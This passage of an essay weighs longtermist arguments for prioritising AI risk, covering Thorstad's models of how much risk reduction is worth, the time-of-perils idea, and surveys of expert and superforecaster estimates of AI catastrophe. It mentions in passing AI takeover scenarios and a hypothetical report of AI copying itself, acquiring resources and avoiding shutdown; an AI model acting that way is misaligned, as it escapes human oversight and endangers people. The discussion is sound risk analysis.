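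Early warnings may have done some harm. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing him, but several people who took the danger seriously early on did go on to build the technology. Chris Olah, whom Matthews met at the 2015 conference, became a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks and co-founded Anthropic, which now makes some of the most capable models. Matthews counts careers like this as bets that paid off. The title of a post by the blogger henryaj, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, raises the opposite possibility, and a reader in the online discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot* observed that foreseeing the course of AI is different from reducing its risks.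 We can't know whether, without the warnings, AI would have come later or been built by less careful people.

A claim that a measure will cut the risk by one in a thousand usually rests on a mechanism that critics can examine. They can ask whether companies would obey a proposed rule, or whether a safety technique also makes models more useful and so speeds up their development. If the claimed reduction is 10^-17, no evidence could show whether the measure lowers the risk or raises it. The effect is also harder to judge when the risk is far off, because a warning given today about a takeover in 2226 could, over two centuries, inspire people who make the takeover more likely. A small initial budget would probably do the most good if spent on research into which measures help, although the people racing to build AI can read the results too.

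## How much future value a cut in risk secures

If 10^16 people could live after us, a programme that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would be worth 10^11 lives, provided humanity were sure to survive every later disaster. It is worth less if a later disaster could still wipe humanity out. David Thorstad challenges longtermism on this basis. He ranks actions by expected value and counts future lives in full, but still denies that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable.

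### The same risk in every century

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's that appears in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Adamczewski (2017), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, had already written a longer account of it, working from Ord's unpublished draft. The model has three assumptions:

1. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v.
2. The risk of extinction is r in every century.
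3. Nothing of value comes after a catastrophe.

Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving the next as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. Anyone who gets through this century has gained a century, worth v, and still has the whole expected future ahead. Together these are worth v ÷ r. The programme raises the chance of getting through by f × r, so the gain is

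(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = fv

The level of risk cancels out, as two examples confirm:

| Risk in every century | Value of the future | Value after halving this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4v | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| 1 per cent | 99v | 99.5v | 0.5v |

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving it for this century removes ten percentage points, but survivors can expect only five centuries, counting this one. If the risk is 1 per cent, halving it removes only half a point, but survivors can expect a hundred centuries.

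Halving this century's risk of extinction would gain half a century of human life, which is enormous, and anyone able to do it should. But even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v, one century of human life, which is far less than 10^16 lives. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, spending a billion dollars on AI safety cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. On their restricted estimate of future lives, this saves a billion lives, at $1 each. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk in every century, the catastrophe would prevent, on average, only five centuries of ten billion lives each, and the same money saves 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. This is still twice as many lives per dollar as bed nets save, but a modest error in the inputs could reverse the ranking.

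Pessimism about risk gives even less support to work on reducing it if one compares cuts of equal size in percentage points. Removing one point of risk is worth v if the risk is 1 per cent in every century, but only 0.05v if it is 20 per cent. Supporters of work on existential risk usually argue that the risk is high, and critics that it is low. Thorstad points out that, without further assumptions, each claim supports the other side. Ord had already made much the same observation in his book. However, a point may be easier to remove from a large risk than from a small one.

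Thorstad also tests assumptions more favourable to longtermists. If the value of each century grows linearly (v, 2v, 3v and so on) and the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving this century's risk gains 2.5v. If value grows with the square of time, it gains 22.5v. With a risk of 1 per cent per century, the gains are 50v and 9,950v, so growth adds most to the gain for people who already think the world fairly safe. He then supposes that a single action could cut the risk in every century by a tenth. With a constant value of v per century and a 20 per cent risk, even that gains only five-ninths of v.

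### If the danger passes

The result changes completely if the risk is high now but will later fall and stay low. This is the time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in each of the next three centuries and 0.1 per cent in every century after that:

- **Value of the safe future, once reached:** 0.999v ÷ 0.001 = 999v.
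- **Chance of reaching it now:** 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 per cent.
- **Chance after halving the first century's risk:** 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 57.6 per cent.
- **Gain:** 6.4 percentage points of 999v, plus about 0.2v from the dangerous centuries themselves, which makes about 64v.

Without the later fall in risk, the gain was 0.5v. Its size depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk then falls. With Thorstad's formula, halving this century's 20 per cent risk has these values:

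| Risk per century afterwards | 3 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 6.6v | 1.8v | 0.6v | 0.5v |
| 0.1 per cent | 64v | 14v | 1.9v | 0.5v |
| 0.01 per cent | 640v | 135v | 15v | 0.5v |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

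So anyone who thinks the present risk is high, and wants to give it priority because of the far future, needs a reason to expect lasting safety fairly soon. Such safety is harder to expect if the risk is high for the usual reason given, that humanity's technology has become so powerful, because more powerful technology should make the danger worse.

### Reasons to expect lasting safety

Sagan thought any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to spread into space. If ten settlements each had a 20 per cent risk of destruction in a century, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. Thorstad doubts that the risks would be independent. An asteroid is unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but the people who think extinction likely are mostly afraid of AI and engineered diseases. He finds it hard to imagine a few colonists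 on Mars defeating a machine that had taken control of the Earth. The distances between stars would give better protection, but settling other star systems will take millennia.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that some settlements might cut themselves off deliberately, and that humanity could have a long future even if only a minority of them survived. In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, a reader suggested that AI might be a danger humanity faces only once, because if the first superintelligent system spares us, any later hostile one will face a rival with a head start. That seems plausible, but then that first system provides most of the safety, and the settlements matter much less.

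Others hope that humanity will grow wiser. Sagan wrote that we had become powerful without becoming equally wise, and Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would cut the risk a thousandfold. A country with a twentieth of the world's people already suffers a twentieth of the loss in a global catastrophe, so uniting the world would make safety at most twenty times as important to its government. As for patience, voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

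I think the argument about unity misses the main benefit of unity. Countries may build dangerous weapons or AI systems because they fear each other, and an agreement that ended the race would remove much of the danger, even if governments cared little about the far future. Ord has suggested a constitution for humanity that would limit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget. If the risk were 10 per cent this century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of never destroying itself. The difficulty is getting a hundred later generations to keep to the agreement.

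Thorstad thinks the best of the arguments he examines is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk might then rise and later fall, as pollution has in some countries. Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most pessimists blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, revised the model to meet this objection. The yearly risk is now proportional to

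A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of the consumption it makes possible that society allows itself. Both α and β are positive, so new technology is dangerous unless people hold back. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption where it was, x falls by half, and the risk changes by a factor of 2 × ¼, which is a half. Society has become safer without anyone becoming poorer.

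This works because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, or roughly that restraint reduces risk faster than technology raises it. Nobody has measured either number for AI. They also assume a planner who chooses the best policy for society, whereas real governments, as Thorstad says, would each prefer to leave the expense to the others. Their model also implies that if humanity can eventually reach safety, faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. Many people worried about AI will dislike that conclusion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make an exception for dangers that come from the speed of change itself, where faster progress could raise or lower the total risk.

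The last reason is AI. In a comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He lists several causes, including settlements in space and cheap detection of new diseases, but two of the most powerful involve AI. AI with good aims could stop AI with bad aims. It could also enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, since it might keep an agreement that successive human generations would break.

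Thorstad leaves this possibility out of his paper, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions to settle there. That is a fair limit for a paper, but it means his main doubts don't apply to the most important reason for giving AI priority. If well-made AI would end the other dangers, making it well could be worth far more than removing an equal amount of risk from any other source. But a reader commenting on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, pointed out that people who think superintelligence is impossible or very distant can't use this argument. And an AI able to police the world for ever would have the kind of power that makes people fear a takeover. If its makers got its aims slightly wrong, or used it for themselves, the lasting stability would make the result worse.

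### How likely lasting safety has to be

Some critics have tried to avoid the need for such reasons. They say that nobody knows the true risk, and that if humanity is still here in eighty centuries, the risk was probably lower than we feared. Suppose the risk is either 20 per cent in every century or 1 per cent in every century, and both are equally likely. The expected risk this century is then 10.5 per cent. People who had survived ten centuries would have good evidence that they lived in the safer world, and should expect a risk of about 3 per cent in the next century.

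The chance that the world is safe makes the expected future longer, but it adds nothing to the value of halving today's risk. Halving the risk gains 0.5v whether the world is dangerous or safe, so it gains 0.5v on average. Most of the long future belongs to the safe world, where there is little risk to remove. One participant in the discussion of Thorstad's paper warned against combining the cut in risk from one world with the long future from another. The argument of longtermists who think the risk is high requires it to be high now and low later in the same world.

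Cutting risk can secure a lot of future value even if lasting safety is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for ever, and a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 0.1 per cent after three centuries. If v is the value of one century, halving this century's risk gains 0.9 × 0.5v + 0.1 × 64v, or about 6.9v. That is nearly fourteen times the gain if the risk were certain to stay at 20 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 10 per cent chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity would survive long enough to reach it. Together these reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, but an estimate that started at 10^52 lives would still be 10^50. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell likewise argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation.

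Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, complains that his opponents assign a probability of 1 per cent where they ought to give evidence, a move he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". The largest estimates require that the risk is very high today, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years without exception. He argues that most stories this specific deserve a tiny probability. He would give less than 10^-100, for example, to a rival story in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He adds that each use of the gambit lowers the final estimate. Someone who assigns a 1 per cent chance each to lasting safety, a vast population and fanaticism being correct has reduced the estimate by a factor of a million.

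Chappell answered that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his starting point as neutral and leave all the persuading to others. Chappell finds it extreme to be confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries ahead.

I think the critics have the stronger argument on this point, at least for moderate claims. The carols have nothing in their favour, whereas people have already made some dangers much smaller and have reasons to go on doing so. Even a small chance of safety is also enough to matter. Suppose that after three centuries with a 20 per cent risk in each, there is some chance of a million safe years, with ten billion lives per century. Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars would do ten times as much good as bed nets if that chance were only about 0.3 per cent. Thorstad's case is stronger against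 the figure of 10^52 lives, where much of the expected value comes from scenarios that nobody has given a good reason to expect.

### Three charges against the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes the related complaint that longtermists, in their calculations, confuse the risk over all time with the risk in one century, ignore background risk and neglect how populations change.

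Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point shows the confusion about time periods. A cut of that size saves 10^8 of 10^16 lives only if it raises the probability that humanity survives for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Humanity must keep its average risk below about two in a million per century to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists estimate for this century. Each generation would have to keep the risk low and trust all later ones to do the same, with no way to punish those that didn't.

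Ord replied that Bostrom's programme doesn't have to bring about this safety, as long as there is some chance that it will come about anyway. He pointed out that relatives of the nautilus, a shelled sea creature, have survived for about 500 million years, so very low rates of extinction do occur in nature. This is a good answer to the charge of error, but the example is weaker evidence about humans, because we can build weapons.

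To show the effect of background risk, Thorstad uses an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1 per cent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. On their most favourable figures, the programme saves a year of life for about 13 cents. But people saved from a pandemic may die in a nuclear war or an AI takeover. If the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme lowers the biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250, more than the roughly $100 the best health charities need to save a year of life.

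The objection about population is that longtermists estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold, when they should estimate how many are likely to be born. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if the world's birth rate settles at 1.66 children per woman, no more than about 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Preventing extinction would then save about as many future lives as in the simple model with a risk of about 20 per cent.

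Thorstad also tests a far more hopeful model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which people settle the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction beats the same money spent on health only if the later risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. If each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone wants to leave it, as Thorstad then supposes, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent a century.

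Ord objected to calling any of these mistakes. He thought Thorstad had replaced one set of assumptions with another, and that projecting today's birth rates over millions of years is probably worse than using the number of people a planet can support. Ord seems right that "mistakes" is the wrong word. But a reader who sees only 10^16 multiplied by 10^-8 would not know about these assumptions, and Thorstad has shown that they can change the answer by many orders of magnitude. People could design software minds to multiply, which would avoid the problem of falling birth rates. Thorstad notes that this could lead longtermists to care more about the safety of digital populations than the safety of human ones.

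### If AI arrives in three hundred years

Suppose that AI capable of taking over will not exist for 300 years, and that other dangers carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction in each century until then. Humanity has only a 51 per cent chance of surviving until the AI arrives. In the other 49 per cent of cases, everything people do today to prepare for it is wasted, so the preparation is worth about half as much as it would be without those other dangers. If they carry a risk of only 1 per cent a century, humanity has a 97 per cent chance of surviving the 300 years, and the preparation keeps almost all of its value.

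Whether nearer dangers should then come first depends on what follows AI. If the risk stays at 20 per cent for ever, removing one percentage point this century is worth 0.05v, about twice as much as removing one in the fourth century, which is worth about 0.026v.

Suppose instead that AI brings a 20 per cent risk of its own in the fourth century, and that risk then falls to 0.1 per cent a century for ever. Humanity's chance of surviving all four dangerous centuries is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Raising any one of those factors from 0.80 to 0.81 improves that chance by about half a percentage point, which is worth about 5v. Cutting AI risk in the fourth century by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as cutting pandemic or nuclear risk by one point today, because humanity has to survive both to reach safety.

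Even in this case, the most favourable for far-off AI, it only ties with the nearer danger. The nearer danger should then usually take priority, because later generations can still work on the far-off one. The same reasoning applies to Cotton-Barratt's early and late arrivals of AI.

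## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and how soon

The simplest form of the argument requires only a nonzero chance of an AI takeover, at any date. Most AI experts who have recently given numerical estimates think the danger is neither tiny nor centuries away. But their estimates vary enormously, partly because they were answering different questions.

### Three recent surveys

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry who answer a new set of questions every month or so. Members of the public answer them too, as do superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In May and June 2026, for the panel's ninth survey, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. That would mean about 800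 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two rates of progress:

| Progress in AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A 2 per cent chance of 800 million deaths comes to 16 million expected deaths, twenty times as many as Nilsson's estimate implied. But the question doesn't correspond exactly to an AI takeover. AI systems could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, and a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI's help might count even though no AI had taken control.

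The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the century's risk of such a catastrophe to AI in the rapid scenario, and roughly 30 per cent in the slow one. These forecasts therefore give more support to putting AI first if one expects rapid progress. The experts also gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Given these figures, Hanson's hope that people will have accidents to learn from is reasonable, although a catastrophe could come before any smaller accident.

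People who work on existential risk are much more worried. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field and in AI safety asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent, with individual answers from 5 to 95 per cent. The question did not mention AI, so the answers include other causes. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 per cent and thought that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad, the possibility Greaves raised.

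People who thought the danger negligible were unlikely to attend this summit. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended essays promoting those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers replied that many attendees had thought about the questions long before. Either way, the 25 per cent figure reflects the views of people who already devote their careers to existential risk, so it is weak evidence for what a newcomer should believe.

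In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about a much shorter period, the next five years. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that organisations carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic result was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and about 17 per cent for misaligned AI, the category closest to takeover.

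But a catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and some had nominated themselves, so the people who rated a risk were probably more worried about it than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

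Their most useful result for the argument may be that the experts lowered their figure for misaligned AI by eight percentage points, to 9 per cent, when asked to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. If that is even roughly right, society could reduce the risk by thousands of times more than the 1 in 100,000 that Greaves and MacAskill assumed for a billion dollars. But nobody specified what the efforts were or what they would cost, so each expert may have imagined something different.

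### When the experts expect it

In April and May 2026 the same panel forecast when AI would outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If it did arrive by then, the median expert put the chance of its arriving by 2039 at one in four, and by 2050 at one in two.

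Multiplying these medians gives a rough timetable, with a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100. The remaining 20 per cent is the chance that such AI arrives after 2100 or never. So the argument about far-off AI concerns a case that experts think unlikely but not absurd.

Karnofsky noted that AI might transform civilisation before it meets such a strict test. The panellists also rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. A score of 9 or 10 is close to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI, and the experts on average gave it a 35 per cent chance. Superforecasters gave almost the same figure, having raised their average over the previous nine months by about twice as much as the experts had.

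The panellists may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025, results on AI benchmarks had outpaced most of their near-term forecasts. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, a new model had already reached 3.1 hours.

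At the February summit, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Nearly everyone there took existential risk seriously, but they disagreed about how much priority it should get. Those who expected AI to reach that level by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards putting in fewer.

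### The 5 per cent figure

News reports often say that AI researchers see a 5 per cent chance of human extinction. The figure comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, carried out in late 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 replied. Each of them answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

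- What is the chance that future advances in AI will cause it? (Median answer: 5 per cent.)
- What is the chance that human inability to control future AI will cause it? (10 per cent.)
- What is the chance that future advances in AI will cause it within the next 100 years? (5 per cent.)

The answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is one way advances in AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. The first and third medians are the same, which would mean that researchers saw almost no danger after the first hundred years. More likely, many of them chose a round number that felt low without thinking much about dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by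 2047.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes several researchers' objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many questions took the danger for granted. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outdo people at everything. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because nobody had explained how AI was supposed to cause human extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at an AI company, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups that worry about existential risk.

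Grace answered her critics two years later in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation had described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have left because they objected to the questions. More tellingly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the figure does not come from a minority who worry a lot about AI. But people who have hardly thought about a subject are not a good source of probabilities for it, which makes the figure less useful as a forecast.

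The most serious difficulty is that people's estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how they are asked. In another study, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before giving the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace doubts that this explains her survey results, since someone who means 0.0001 per cent would type 0 or 1, not 5. But she concedes that AI researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and that it is unclear how many had literal extinction in mind. The survey does refute the claim that nobody who builds AI is worried about it, which was one of her reasons for running it.

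### A tournament on the end of the world

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether experts and good forecasters would agree about such dangers if they had time to argue. The 169 participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and forecasters, and finally in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

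The two groups hardly moved towards each other. As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report, these were their final medians for AI by 2100:

| By 2100, AI causes | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is the lower estimate of extinction, but it would still mean about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people. It is also nearly four times the 0.1 per cent that Greaves and MacAskill used to argue that spending on AI safety does more good than spending on bed nets. Not all forecasters with good records give low estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming no other catastrophe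 happens first.

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* shows that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the median expert had expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved.

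Over all the resolved questions, the experts and the other group were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Participants who forecast the short run well were about as worried about the long run as the rest, so these results don't show that the experts were right about extinction.

The chance that AI causes extinction this century is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about the first. If a superforecaster reached 0.38 per cent by giving such AI an even chance of arriving by 2100, becoming certain that it will arrive would double his estimate to 0.76 per cent, still only a quarter of the experts' figure. To go higher, he would have to decide that the AI would be more dangerous than he had thought, which he might do if he expected it earlier,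 because there would be less time to prepare.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Some readers thought the tournament had failed because its participants had too little time, or because the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments. So in April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others familiar with the subject. Many of them had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

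Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read the other side's case, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view, which they did well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to react to GPT-4, which came out just before the project, not because of anything a sceptic had told them.

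Here an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for a million years. This excludes a takeover in which the machines keep a large human population alive. But the definition doesn't explain the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, which remained when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years. The sceptics put the chance of that at 1 per cent and the concerned group put it at 32 per cent.

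The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The best they found was a report that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world, published by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body. The median sceptic gave such a report a 1 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 per cent. The median sceptic said it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, to 1 per cent. For a typical pair, learning whether the report had appeared would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

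The sceptics and the concerned group differed more deeply over what counts as evidence. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, because past events don't support their prediction. Another replied that this doesn't excuse them, since long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong. Both points seem fair. They give a newcomer good reason to doubt an estimate of 25 per cent, but not to settle on 0.1 per cent.

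### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. They counted extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10, provided that AI or its misuse was the cause. The median answers were:

| Severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
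|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30 per cent because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

The two groups differed by a factor of more than a hundred about existential catastrophe this century, but nearly agreed about severe harm over a thousand years. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics expected a long delay after that, because they thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and firms would take time to adopt the new technology. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned participants gave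 a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, though three sceptics said never. One sceptic told a concerned participant that his own view would be "substantially different" if they were discussing the twenty-second century or later.

The argument for prioritising AI even if it is far off is therefore much more important than it appears from the recent surveys. It hardly matters for the concerned group, who place about nine-tenths of the danger before 2100, but the sceptics place about four-fifths of it afterwards. The sceptics can't dismiss that later danger as a minute probability, because their own median estimate for it is in the tens of per cent. To justify giving AI a low priority, they need to argue, as Hanson does, that people can do little about it yet, or else apply a discount rate to future harm.

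The figures are also relevant to Thorstad's challenge. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, the concerned group's forecast falls from nearly 0.5 per cent a year in this century to about 0.001 per cent a year after 2200. This pattern is a time of perils, at least for AI. The sceptics' forecast rises slightly in the next century and then falls to about a quarter of its present level. A longtermist who adopts the sceptics' forecast therefore has less reason to think that surviving this century secures a long future.

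These forecasts are weak evidence. They come from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as the year 3000. The 30 per cent also includes outcomes other than extinction. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' median forecasts for the various routes to extinction add up to about 0.06 per cent, while their median for a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI is 4 per cent. If most of the risk they see after 2100 is also of this kind, much of it might be reversible and therefore not existential by Bostrom's definition.

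Even so, several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity should bring the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both are far too high. That is a strong endorsement of the modest conclusion from someone the organisers had recruited as a sceptic. But it goes too far as a rule for setting priorities, since a society facing several such dangers would want to know if one was twenty-five times as likely as another.

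### Three years or several decades

One question pushed the two groups further apart: whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned participants said this would reassure them greatly, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference. One of the five researchers was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and later led AI safety at a US government institute.

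Christiano has since given a more alarming forecast, telling an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, also warned at the event that superintelligence was closer than expected.

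Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the chance within three years at nearly 50 per cent, though EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) adds that this assumes AI companies take no proactive steps. In an interview published the same week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He had recently joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but his warning seems unlikely to be marketing, because he wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could keep them from being stolen.

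Few experts go as far as Christiano. If a takeover had a one in three chance of killing a tenth of humanity, his 50 per cent would imply about a 17 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by late 2029. The median panellist gave 1 per cent by 2030, even assuming rapid progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had already noted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

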